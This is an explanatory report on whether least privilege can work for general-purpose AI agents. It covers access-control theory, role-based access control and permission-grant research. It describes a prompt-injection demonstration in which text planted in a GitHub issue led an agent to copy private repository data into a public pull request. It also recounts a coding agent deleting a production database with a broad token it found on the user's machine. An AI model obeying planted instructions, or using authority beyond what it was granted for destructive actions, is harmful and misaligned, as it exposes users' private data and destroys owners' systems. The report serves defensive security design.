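# Can least privilege work for general-purpose AI agents whose needed permissions are unknown in advance?

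## What is least privilege, and why is it hard to apply to a general-purpose agent?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program should hold only the permissions its job needs. A program that prints payslips should be able to read salary records but not the company's email. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder made the rule one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, asking that every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error can harm only what the program can reach. The rule also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

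Official guidance now applies least privilege to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions for a user. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks developers to limit the tools available to each agent. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tells organisations not to let agents run with administrator rights. Neither document is legally binding. In its own guidance, Google goes further than the 1975 wording by asking that an agent's permissions keep changing to match its current task, whereas older practice reduced them once.

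The 1975 wording assumes that somebody knows what "the job" is, which is true for most software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Android phone app. A developer builds the app for a fixed set of tasks, picks its permissions from a list and shows them to the user at installation. An analyst can then read the code and check whether the app needs those permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted that changing access while a system runs, at the request of the running programs, adds a great deal of complexity, and a general-purpose agent works under those conditions all the time.

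### Planner, tools and credentials

An agent's planner, usually a language model, chooses what the agent does. It works with tools, which are operations that other software carries out for it, such as searching a mailbox or saving a file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model receives a description of each tool and emits a structured call. The host program then executes the call and returns the result to the model, which may influence the model's next choice.

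At some point on this path, software presents a credential, the token or key that lets the agent use a permission, and the service receiving the request checks it. Surapani and colleagues point out that four separate parties may be involved: the user who wanted the task done, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. Checking the credential alone does not show the service what the user asked for.

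*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a website where programmers keep their projects in folders called repositories. The assistant connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. The user can access 50 repositories, two public and 48 private, and gives the assistant a single access token that covers them all. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write data.

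The basic vocabulary of access control fits this case:

- A *permission* is a rule allowing one kind of operation on one resource, such as writing to one repository.
- A *grant* is a decision that gives an agent one or more permissions under stated conditions. Here the user makes one grant, by creating the token, and the token is the credential.
- A *scope* is a named bundle of operations that a token allows, as in OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program into an account on another. This token carries the scope "repo", which takes in every repository the user can access.
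- *Authority* is everything the agent can actually cause to happen, directly or through tools and credentials within its reach. It includes what a forgotten key on the same computer would allow, even if nobody meant the agent to have that key.
- *Ambient authority* is authority that applies to every request a program makes because of who it runs as. The assistant sends the same token whether it is reading one issue or overwriting a file in another repository.
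- The *blast radius* is the damage that this authority would allow if the agent erred or an attacker took it over.

If every tool acted on every repository, 40 tools and 50 repositories would make 2,000 tool–repository pairs, 800 of which could involve writing. The actual numbers are lower because some tools do not act on a repository. Three tasks show how few of these pairs the assistant needs at any one time, and the different ways those needs become clear.

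| | What the user asks | What the work needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) of one public repository | Two read-only tools on that repository |
| Task 2 | Fix a failing build, the automatic process that turns code into a working program | Reading the code of one repository, then writing to it |
| Task 3 | Fix another failing build | Access to a private repository nobody mentioned, where the agent finds the fault midway |

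Task 1 uses two of the 2,000 pairs the token allows. A token limited to reading that repository would work just as well, but it would stop the assistant from writing the fix in Task 2. In Task 3, even a careful user who listed the permissions beforehand would have left out the repository the assistant needed, because the user did not know where the fault was either.

### One request, many possible programs

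Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because the user states a goal and leaves the steps open. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the user's machine or send them to an outside service. Both produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company. Permission to process the records locally does not include permission to send them out, and the request for a report does not determine which the agent will do.

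Christodorescu and colleagues note that a security policy normally comes from a developer who knows what the software is for, or from analysis of the code. Neither source is available for an agent, they argue, because it in effect composes many programs as it goes, so nobody wrote a program for the particular task and there is no fixed code to analyse. Whoever sets permissions for the agent as a whole therefore has to cover every program it might compose. For an assistant that should help with anything, those permissions come close to everything the user can do. The alternative is to set permissions for each task, which requires predicting them from a sentence or two of ordinary language and assumes that each task has a single smallest set of permissions.

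Like a general-purpose agent, a command-line shell can run almost anything its user can, but it executes commands that a person or script has already written. The agent chooses its commands after it has started reading, and some of what it reads comes from strangers.

Predicting which permissions an agent needs can look simple until the user makes a second request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to post a comment on issue 745 of a project on GitLab, a service similar to GitHub, saying that the work is done. A tight policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the system can wipe the agent's working memory and derive a new policy from the new request, which is safe but discards useful context. It can instead adjust the old policy, but that is riskier because the memory already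 contains text from the issue page, which anyone may have written.

While summarising, the agent may find that issue 745 depends on another issue and decide to read that one as well. Most users would welcome this. But an agent that takes direction from what it reads is also open to *prompt injection*, in which it treats text in that material as an instruction from its user. It cannot ignore all outside text that tells it how to act, because tool documentation is also text of this kind. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful direction from harmful direction by where it came from and how much it changes the task. They add that agents have difficulty establishing the origin of an instruction. Zhou and Zhang base the distinction on authority. A retrieved document may supply facts for a decision, but its presence in the model's context does not authorise any action.

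### Two ways a broad token does harm

A published attack resembles the 50-repository example. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration that the security company ran in May 2025 on repositories it had set up for the purpose, so no real user lost data. The researchers posted an issue in a public repository containing a simple Pacman game. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes the opening of the planted text, which praised the project, lamented that its author was not better known, and proposed fixing this by reading the README file (the introductory page) of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter.

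The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It copied material from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. By default, the application asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

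Every call used a permission that the token had, and GitHub's server code had no fault to repair. The request was essentially Task 1, which needs no access to private repositories. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the leak. Willison attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. With the narrower token, the planted text could still have reached the model, but the model could not have read the private data or published it.

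Later safeguards cover parts of the problem. GitHub (2025) added a scan for passwords and keys in tool calls involving public repositories. It would catch a leaked access token, but not a salary or a moving plan. Invariant Labs proposed a rule, enforced by its own product, that limits an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have blocked this attack, but it would also block Task 3, where the legitimate work involves more than one repository.

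The second case involved no attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental firms. According to the founder's account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds with one API call to the hosting provider, Railway. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry.

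In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and judged deletion a reasonable step. It sent the delete command using a long-lived token it had found on the user's machine. Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but this one covered the whole account, the widest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, although the same action on its website could be undone for 48 hours.

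Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting loss was much smaller than it first appeared, and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The case still shows why authority and permission need separate names. Nobody had decided to let this agent delete production data, but a key within its reach gave it the power to do so. A review of what its owner meant to grant would have missed that danger. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such events, and its count does not show how common they are, but it does suggest that PocketOS was not an isolated incident.

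### Over-privilege before agents

Least privilege was poorly followed even before agents were in wide use. Parkinson and colleagues cite two measurements from that period. A 2023 analysis by Microsoft found that users and programs in cloud systems used only 1% of the permissions they had been given. A 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that GitHub runs automatically, for instance to test new code) were over-privileged.

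The Microsoft figure needs some care because it comes from a company that sells tools for managing permissions, and because some unused permissions are needed for rare emergencies. The workflow figure is stronger evidence. A workflow is written before it runs, so its author could in principle list the permissions it needs, yet almost none of the workflows had permissions that tight. Part of the failure therefore has nothing to do with unpredictable software. Narrow permissions take effort to set up, and broad ones usually cause no visible trouble.

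A related reason excess authority persists, according to Parkinson and colleagues, is that the people who hold it never use most of it. An employee who could delete a database will usually go years without trying. That restraint has protected many badly configured systems, but it protects them less well from an agent, which may try a destructive command as one step in a repair or because a stranger suggested it in text the agent read.

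### Exposure and autonomy

An agent with no permissions can't do any damage, but it can't do any work either. Any way of limiting agents therefore has to be judged on both exposure (how much damage the agent could do) and autonomy (how much work it can do on its own).

*Exposure* is what authority the agent holds, how far that authority reaches and how long the agent holds it. Parkinson and colleagues propose combining these into a measure called authority-time, which adds up the authority an agent holds above its resting level over the course of a task. A rough version for the coding assistant multiplies the number of tool–repository pairs it can use by the minutes it can use them. If Task 1 takes ten minutes and needs two pairs, the total is 20 pair-minutes. The broad token gives up to 20,000 pair-minutes over the same period, or about 86 million if it stays valid for 30 days.

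Such a sum counts reading an issue the same as overwriting a file, so a serious version has to weight operations by what they can change. What a token allows also matters separately from how long it lasts. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so shortening the token's life from a month to an hour would not have helped if the agent had found it within that hour. The combination of permissions matters too, as the GitHub attack showed.

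*Autonomy* is how much work the agent gets done unattended. Its three parts are the share of tasks the agent finishes, the number of wrongful refusals (where the system blocks an operation the task needed), and the number of times the agent has to interrupt a person. The broad token does very well on autonomy because it lets the assistant attempt all three tasks without a refusal or a question. The token that fits Task 1 reduces exposure to two pairs but leaves Tasks 2 and 3 unfinished unless someone is there to widen it. The broad token's failure is *over-grant*, giving a permission the task does not need, and the narrow token's is *under-grant*, withholding one that it does.

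A good record on finished tasks is weak evidence of low exposure, meaning few unauthorised effects that the agent could have caused. An assistant with the broad token could summarise issues correctly for a year, even though on any day a planted issue could have led it to access the 48 private repositories. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should look both at what an agent did and at the unauthorised effects that remained possible, because an agent can complete its task by a route its user never authorised. Low exposure doesn't rule out harm either, since an agent with exactly the right permission can still write a bad fix to the right repository.

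## Does a task have one smallest set of permissions, and can it be known in advance?

Giving an agent exactly the permissions its task needs assumes that the task has a single smallest set of sufficient permissions and that someone can find it before the work starts. But no method can compute the smallest set for every program. A task that allows several plans may need different permissions under each, and even a fixed plan can have two smallest sets with no agreed way to rank them. In practice, some of these problems cause much more trouble than others.

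### What nobody can compute in general

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, discussed the first obstacle in his essay *Least Privilege and More* (in *Computer Systems*, Herbert and Spärck Jones, 2003). He wrote about extensions, pieces of downloaded code that add functions to an existing program, such as a spell-checker for a word processor. He defined the least-privilege policy for an extension as the one that grants the minimum it needs to meet a given specification of its job. The spell-checker should be able to read the open document and a dictionary, and to read and write a file of the user's own spellings.

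Computing that minimum involves proving that the extension meets its specification with those privileges, since otherwise they aren't sufficient. Whether a program meets its specification is undecidable for general-purpose programming languages, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. Schneider allowed that specialised languages might exist in which the minimum is computable, and suggested starting with specifications that only require some condition to hold throughout a run. His argument rules out a general method for computing minimum permissions, but not a method for one narrow kind of job.

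Schneider's other objection matters more for agents. The calculation requires a specification, but a person who downloads a spell-checker knows only roughly what it should do and would not think to list the dictionary, the file of local spellings or a temporary file on another machine. The supplier could provide a detailed specification, but few users could review it. A user who trusts the supplier's specification might as well trust the supplier's code, and an agent has no fixed code to trust.

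Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied a different question, whether a right can leak. A right leaks if, starting from a given set of permissions, some sequence of allowed commands can put it where it was absent before. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and rights in the cells. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns.

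Such a table can provably imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each row stands for one cell of the machine's memory tape, and ownership rights link the rows in order. Other rights record the symbol in each cell and the machine's current state. One right appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can decide for every protection system whether a right can leak.

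Harrison and colleagues qualified their result by comparing it with one about programming-language grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people write grammars for real languages and prove them unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for deciding leakage when each command performs a single operation, a case they admitted was unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is. Leakage is also decidable, though still very hard in the worst case, if no command can create new users or resources.

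Researchers disagreed about how reassuring such special cases were. Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter. But Sandhu found in *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (1992) that most security policies of practical interest fall into the undecidable cases of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's 1976 model.

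None of this tells us how much access a task needs. If the coding assistant has no tool for inviting collaborators or creating tokens, its row in the table never gains a right, so no right can leak to it in the 1976 sense. But its token covers all 50 repositories, which is still much too broad for summarising the issues in one repository.

Recent work applies similar mathematics to agents. *SoK* (2025) proves that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary agent, whether it will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) construct an agent that runs one program and requests a dangerous one if the first ever finishes. Predicting whether this agent misbehaves means predicting whether the first program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. Limiting the agent's context, stored values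 and running time makes the question decidable, provided an algorithm can recognise the dangerous programs. The question is then PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems.

Access control can avoid much of this difficulty because it doesn't have to predict anything. When a request arrives, GitHub can compare it with the token's permissions and refuse a write to a repository the token doesn't cover, regardless of which program sent the request or why.

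Judging requests by what a program does is harder. Franco and Gershenson prove that no filter can block every program equivalent to a given dangerous one while letting all others through. A list of approved tools has a related weakness if it includes an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, because the dangerous program can then be passed to it as data. Coding assistants commonly run code, so limiting what their credentials can reach protects more reliably than limiting which tools they can call.

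### Different plans need different permissions

Zhou and Zhang treat least privilege as partly a problem of choosing a plan. Let Π<sub>q</sub>(g) stand for the plans that would achieve goal g to at least quality q. Let A(π) be the permissions that a plan π requires, and G the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π<sub>q</sub>(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

or in words, a good enough plan that needs nothing outside the current grant.

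Their report-writing assistant shows why the search matters. Suppose that local processing and the outside service would both give an accurate and complete report. Software that is given only the plan with the outside service can remove every permission that plan doesn't need and still allow the disclosure, because the plan requires it. The remaining permissions exceed what the task needs, since local processing would produce the report without the disclosure.

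If several plans fit within the grant, Zhou and Zhang would compare the access and disclosure each one requires, its running cost and the effort it asks of the user. If no plan fits, the agent can request a specific addition to the grant, offer a reduced result or ask what the user meant. Some plans cannot be clearly ranked. For example, one may need sensitive files on the user's machine, while another may need to send less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang think the useful output then is a set of adequate plans with their trade-offs stated.

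Using the formula requires someone to judge which plans are good enough and list the permissions each requires. That is often impossible before the agent has investigated, as in Task 3, the second failing build.

Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest *staged authorisation*. The user first allows limited exploration. The agent uses what it learns to look for a plan that works within the permissions it already has, and it requests any extra permission separately. This helps because choosing a plan may take less access than carrying it out. In Task 3, the assistant could start with read access to the failing project and its build log. If the log pointed to a private repository, the assistant could ask to read that repository, and later to write to it, while the user's other repositories stayed closed.

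However, exploration carries risks, because reading brings private data into the model's context and exposes the agent to planted instructions, as in the Invariant Labs demonstration. Under staged authorisation, such an instruction could prompt the agent to ask for more access, and the safeguard would then depend on the user recognising the request as odd. Zhou and Zhang ask that approval screens explain what the extra access would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

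### Two smallest sets for the same plan

Even when the plan is fixed, the permissions may not be, because services offer permissions in bundles. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this leaves a task without a single smallest choice. Xu treats a task as a set of operations and uses "grant" for the set of scopes an agent receives. The other definitions build on these:

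- The *authority footprint* of a grant is every operation that its scopes allow.
- A *sufficient grant* is one whose footprint includes every operation in the task.
- A sufficient grant is *minimal* if no other sufficient grant has a footprint that lies strictly inside its own.
- An *antichain* is a set of grants in which no footprint contains another.

A task's minimal sufficient grants form an antichain, meaning that none of them contains another. If there is only one, it is the task's unique smallest grant. If there are several, which one is smallest depends on what is counted.

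Xu's clearest example is reading the metadata (descriptive information) of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two scopes is sufficient on its own, and both are minimal.

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods (operations) allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change state | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

The `bigquery` scope covers less but allows more changes. A company worried about tampering would choose the read-only scope, and one worried about leaks might choose `bigquery`. It seems odd that a scope Google calls read-only would include 61 state-changing methods. Xu infers changes from the type of web request, allowing for requests that only look like writes, so the figure is best treated as an estimate.

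To see how common such ties are, Xu used Google's and Microsoft's published tables of the scopes or permissions that authorise each operation. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods in 517 programming interfaces. Microsoft's cover the 919 permissions of Graph, its common interface to services such as Teams. Xu generated the tasks from these tables, not from observations of real agents' work. A Google resource task consists of all the methods for one type of resource, and a Graph task groups operations whose web addresses begin the same way. A program then listed every minimal sufficient grant for each task.

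Between 29.8% and 33.3% of Graph tasks had no single smallest set of permissions, depending on the mode of authorisation, though the highest figure is based on only 24 tasks. The share for Google resource tasks was 3.2%. These rates describe the two catalogues, but how often a working agent encounters such a task depends on what people ask it to do, and Xu knows of no public record of that.

Xu links Google's lower rate to its finer scopes, which suggests that ties depend more on how vendors divide permissions than on the tasks. A vendor could remove any tie by offering a permission for only the operations that the competing grants share. If services offered every operation separately, the smallest grant for a fixed list of operations would be that list. Vendors have reason not to go that far, because long lists of permissions are hard to manage. Xu's tables also omit limits by resource,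 such as access to one repository out of 50, and Xu expects that including them could only add ties.

Tied grants can differ greatly in how much they let an agent do. To edit a message in a Teams channel, an agent can use a minimal grant that reaches 6 endpoints (addresses at which a program calls an operation) or another that reaches 265. Microsoft assigns nearly every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these levels often don't settle the choice, because 67.4% of tied pairs in one of the two main modes and 74.4% in the other have equal levels. In one of those pairs, one option reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11.

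Other measures do not reliably break these ties. Xu scored each grant by the operations it allows, the changes it can make, the services it reaches and whether it includes administrative functions. For 28.7% of the tied Google pairs, and 15.7% and 23.4% of pairs in the main Graph modes, two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders.

Granting permissions step by step, as an agent discovers its needs, rarely caused excess permissions to accumulate in Xu's test of 23,448 synthetic workflows, each made of two to eight methods from a single Google interface. Taking the narrowest minimal grant at every step led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. Even a selector that always took the widest minimal grant exceeded that minimum in only 5.5% of workflows.

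This suggests that a general-purpose agent that can't foresee all its steps loses very little by choosing permissions well one step at a time. However, the test covered only Google's finely divided scopes, and no workflow used more than one interface. It also didn't evaluate whether the steps were a sensible way to do the job.

Xu also tested whether language models choose well from a list of sufficient permission grants. Xu gave six frontier models 285 Graph tasks, each with a mix of minimal and larger grants, and told them to choose the one that added the least authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the narrowest grant, the one allowing the fewest operations, in only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four risk measures and better on at least one. A minimal grant can be worse than another option because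 the other may allow fewer operations overall, even if it includes a few that the minimal grant lacks.

In a separate test where every option was minimal, the models chose the narrowest one 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names of the permissions, and 79.9% of the time when Xu added the number of operations each grant allowed. A real agent has a harder job because it must write its own request, and it may ask for too little or name a scope that does not exist.

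### What "least" can still mean

Once the operations are listed and the vendor has published its catalogue, finding the minimal grants is an ordinary search. Xu's program completed this search for every task in the study, so undecidability was no obstacle at that stage. The difficulty is in turning a sentence of ordinary language into the list of operations. "Least" therefore has a definite meaning for a stated plan and a stated catalogue, although choosing between tied sets of grants also requires a stated view of which risks matter most. It has no such meaning for a general-purpose agent considered apart from its tasks, and Parkinson and colleagues conclude that no single fixed set of permissions can give such an agent least privilege.

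When several permission sets tie for smallest, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The BigQuery choice depends on whether an organisation fears leaks more than tampering, and software has no basis for deciding that for it. Asking every time would make the agent much less autonomous. An organisation could instead state its preference once, such as read-only scopes unless the task has to write, and let software apply it.

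Another option is to aim for "enough" and measure any excess above it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) scores an agent's actions on six separate scales:

- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading secrets
- affecting a wide area
- leaving lasting changes

Each task has a reviewed limit on every scale, and only authority above a limit counts as excess. This avoids ranking different kinds of risk against each other, and it records a request for too much authority even when a safeguard blocks the command. But someone has to review the limits for each task, so the method works better for training and testing than for new requests.

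Schneider thought the minimum might be most useful as a benchmark. He compared it with Belady's rule for managing computer memory, which requires knowing which data a program will use next. No computer can follow that rule while the program runs, but engineers can measure practical methods against it. Similarly, a security policy is worse than the ideal if it allows additional attacks or blocks useful extensions. For actual enforcement, Schneider proposed one policy for all extensions instead of a separate minimum for each. The policy would protect the assumptions the host program depends on, and he accepted that it would sometimes be too loose or too strict.

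After a task is finished, an agent's log provides a rough version of this benchmark. For Task 3, the owner can compare the repositories the assistant read and changed with the 50 it could have reached. But a log covers only what the agent did. If the report-writing assistant sent its records to an outside service, the log would show that it used that permission, but not that it could have written the report without the records leaving the user's machine.

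## What happens when an agent's permissions come from roles?

Role-based access control (RBAC) sets permissions for each kind of job, so nobody has to work out the smallest set that each task needs. An administrator decides what permissions a bank teller needs, attaches them to a "teller" role and assigns that role to every teller. Many large organisations already manage staff access this way, so roles are an obvious first choice for agents.

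### Users, roles and sessions

*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) formally describes RBAC for companies and civilian agencies, where the organisation owns the data and employees should not pass on access as they please. For example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but cannot give that right to a nurse. The unit of permission is a *transaction*, which is a procedure together with the data it works on. A teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one need the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different procedures, so their roles can have different permissions.

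Under the three rules of role-based access control, a user can run a transaction only if the user is acting in a role, the organisation has authorised the user for that role, and the role includes the transaction. The organisation can add further limits, such as letting a trainee in the supervisor role run only some of that role's transactions.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, connected users (U), roles (R) and permissions (P) through two relations:

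- *Permission assignment*, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions each role carries.
- *User assignment*, UA ⊆ U × R, records which roles each user holds.

A user works in a *session* and activates some or all of the roles they hold. If roles(s) is the set of roles active in session s, the permissions available are

perms(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s) },

or in words, everything that any active role allows. Someone with a powerful role can leave it switched off until a task needs it, which is how the model supports least privilege. It doesn't enforce least privilege, though. The user decides which roles to activate, and a security officer can still put too much into a role.

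Sandhu and colleagues also described two extensions. In a *role hierarchy*, a senior role inherits the permissions of a junior one, so a physician can do everything a health-care provider can, and more. *Constraints* rule out some arrangements, most often by making two roles mutually exclusive. They are mainly used for *separation of duty*, which prevents one person from completing a sensitive job alone, for example by both requesting and approving a payment. In the 1996 model, users were human beings, but Sandhu and colleagues noted that the concept of a user could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents".

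### Why roles suited people

Staff usually change more often than jobs do. When a teller leaves, the administrator removes one role assignment and gives the replacement the same role. Ferraiolo and Kuhn considered roles the only logical choice for an organisation with high turnover.

*2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010) estimated that roles would manage at least some permissions for just over half of users at large American organisations by the end of 2010. For a financial firm with 10,000 employees, it estimated that easier upkeep and review of access rules would save about $1.1 million a year. The saving in IT staff time for setting up access was only about $24,000. One respondent explained that managers who approve access understand business roles but not the names of mainframe transactions. The study was for the US National Institute of Standards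 and Technology, which had helped to develop role-based access control and so had an interest in a good result. The study also found substantial costs, and putting roles in place took an average of 18 months.

These benefits depend on three conditions set out in *Role-Based Access Control in Retrospect* (Franqueira and Wieringa, 2012). An organisation should have far fewer roles than users, its roles should be stable, and it should know which permissions people need before they ask for access. A company running hundreds of copies of an invoice-processing agent might meet all three. The coding assistant with 50 repositories meets none of them well, because it is a single user whose job changes with every request. In Task 3, nobody knows that it needs access to the private repository until it is halfway through the task.

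### Role explosion across 50 repositories

Suppose an administrator replaces the assistant's broad token with one read role and one write role for each repository, where the write role also allows reading. That makes 100 roles. Task 1 (summarising issues) and Task 2 (fixing a build in one repository) each need only one role, but Task 3 needs two because it involves two repositories.

If every task must have a dedicated role, the administrator needs roles for every possible pair of repositories. There are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and each repository in a pair can be open for reading or writing, so the pairs require 1,225 × 4 = 4,900 roles. Sets of three repositories require 156,800. If a task can use any number of repositories, a role can grant no access, read access or write access to each of the 50, which gives 3<sup>50</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, possible roles. This growth is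 called *role explosion*.

No organisation would create all of those roles, and experience with human users suggests that the theoretical total can be misleading. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes Dresdner Bank, which defined a role as an official position combined with a job function. Its 65 positions and 368 functions allowed 23,920 roles, but the bank used only about 1,300 for some 40,000 users. Most combinations, such as a secretary who sits on the board, never occurred.

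The bank could keep the number of roles down because its personnel database recorded which combinations existed and updated the access system every night. No such record exists for the assistant's next task. Franqueira and Wieringa describe a similar difficulty with outside contractors, whose needs often become clear late. The organisation either creates a role for almost every contractor or fits contractors into existing roles that allow too much.

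Some companies have many more roles than Dresdner Bank did. *An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty* (Colantonio, Di Pietro and Ocello, 2008) describes a large private company with 90,287 users, 12,314 permissions and 16,755 roles. It had more roles than permissions, and about 19 roles for every 100 users, compared with about three at the bank. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) attributes the growth in roles partly to conditions like the time of day. If access depends on n yes-or-no conditions, a system that uses only roles may need 2<sup>n</sup> versions of a role. This is one reason some organisations use rules based on attributes.

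### Who switches the roles on?

The explosion disappears if the assistant holds the 100 small roles and activates only the ones a task needs. A session combines the permissions of its active roles, so each of the 3<sup>50</sup> combinations matches some selection from the 100. In Task 3, the assistant could activate a second role partway through.

But something has to choose the roles for each task. If the planner chooses, text planted in an issue can influence the choice. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the instructions that sent the agent into private repositories could also have led it to activate the read roles for them. The assistant's authority would still cover all 50 repositories. Letting the planner activate roles does prevent some accidents, because a mistaken write fails if the role for that repository is off. It also leaves a useful record of which roles were activated.

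If the user chooses the roles, planted text cannot activate one directly, but the user has to be available for every task, and also partway through Task 3. Separate software could instead choose the roles by predicting from the request which ones are necessary, but the protection would then depend on how good its predictions are.

| Arrangement | Roles to maintain | Who chooses for each task | Repositories a hijacked agent could reach |
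|---|---|---|---|
| Small roles, all active | 100 | Nobody | All 50 |
| Small roles, activated by the planner | 100 | The planner | All 50 |
| Small roles, activated by the user | 100 | The user | Those the user activated |
| A dedicated role for every combination | About 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | The user or an administrator | Those in the chosen role |

The difficulty predates AI agents. In lecture slides, Sandhu uses the term "RBAC conundrum" for the choice among turning on all of a user's roles, only one, or a subset the user selects. Dresdner Bank's system had no sessions, so an employee covering for a sick colleague had the permissions of both jobs at once. Schaad and colleagues identified this as a weakness for both least privilege and separation of duty.

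### Shorter lists of roles

A *parameterised role* is a template with a blank in it. Two templates, reader(x) and writer(x), could replace the assistant's 100 roles. The administrator or software would fill in the repository's name when assigning the role. Franqueira and Wieringa give the example of a hospital where doctors may open only their own patients' records. Without parameters, plain RBAC needs a separate "doctor-X" role for every doctor.

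Dresdner Bank did something similar with its branches. Financial advisers could have the same role at every branch, but one application also checked an adviser's branch, as recorded in the personnel database, and refused access to accounts held elsewhere. For the assistant, the first repository's name may come from the user's request, but in Task 3 the second comes from the agent's own investigation. Templates reduce the number of definitions, but they don't determine who should supply the repository names.

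*Role mining* starts from the permissions users already have and searches for roles that would grant the same permissions. Suppose one agent can read repositories 1 and 2, another can read 2 and 3, and a third can read all three. Two roles are enough because the first agent can hold a role covering 1 and 2, the second can hold a role covering 2 and 3, and the third can hold both.

Finding the fewest roles is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems with no known fast method. The proof uses the *set basis problem*, which is to find the smallest collection of sets whose unions produce every set on a given list. This problem is known to be NP-complete, and it is the same as finding the fewest roles if each user's permissions are a set on the list and each role is a set in the collection.

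Ene, Horne and colleagues found that even approximating the minimum is hard in the worst case, but their methods solved the cases they met in practice within minutes. *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (2012) raises a more practical objection, that many mined roles look artificial to the administrators who have to assign them. It favours roles that also fit users left out of the mining. For an agent, the comparable test would be whether the roles fit tasks left out of the mining.

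Role mining also preserves any excess permissions in its input. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) requires the mined roles to reproduce the existing authorisations. The coding assistant is one user with access to everything, so the smallest correct set of roles is a single role that allows everything. Mining its activity logs could give narrower roles, but these would omit any repository that earlier tasks had not used, including the one needed in Task 3.

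### Forbidden combinations

Separation of duty can be static or dynamic. Under a static rule, nobody who can initiate payments can also authorise them. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this might be too rigid for some businesses, so they also described a dynamic rule that lets one person hold both roles but not authorise a payment they initiated. To enforce the dynamic rule, the system has to check who initiated the payment as well as which roles the person authorising it holds.

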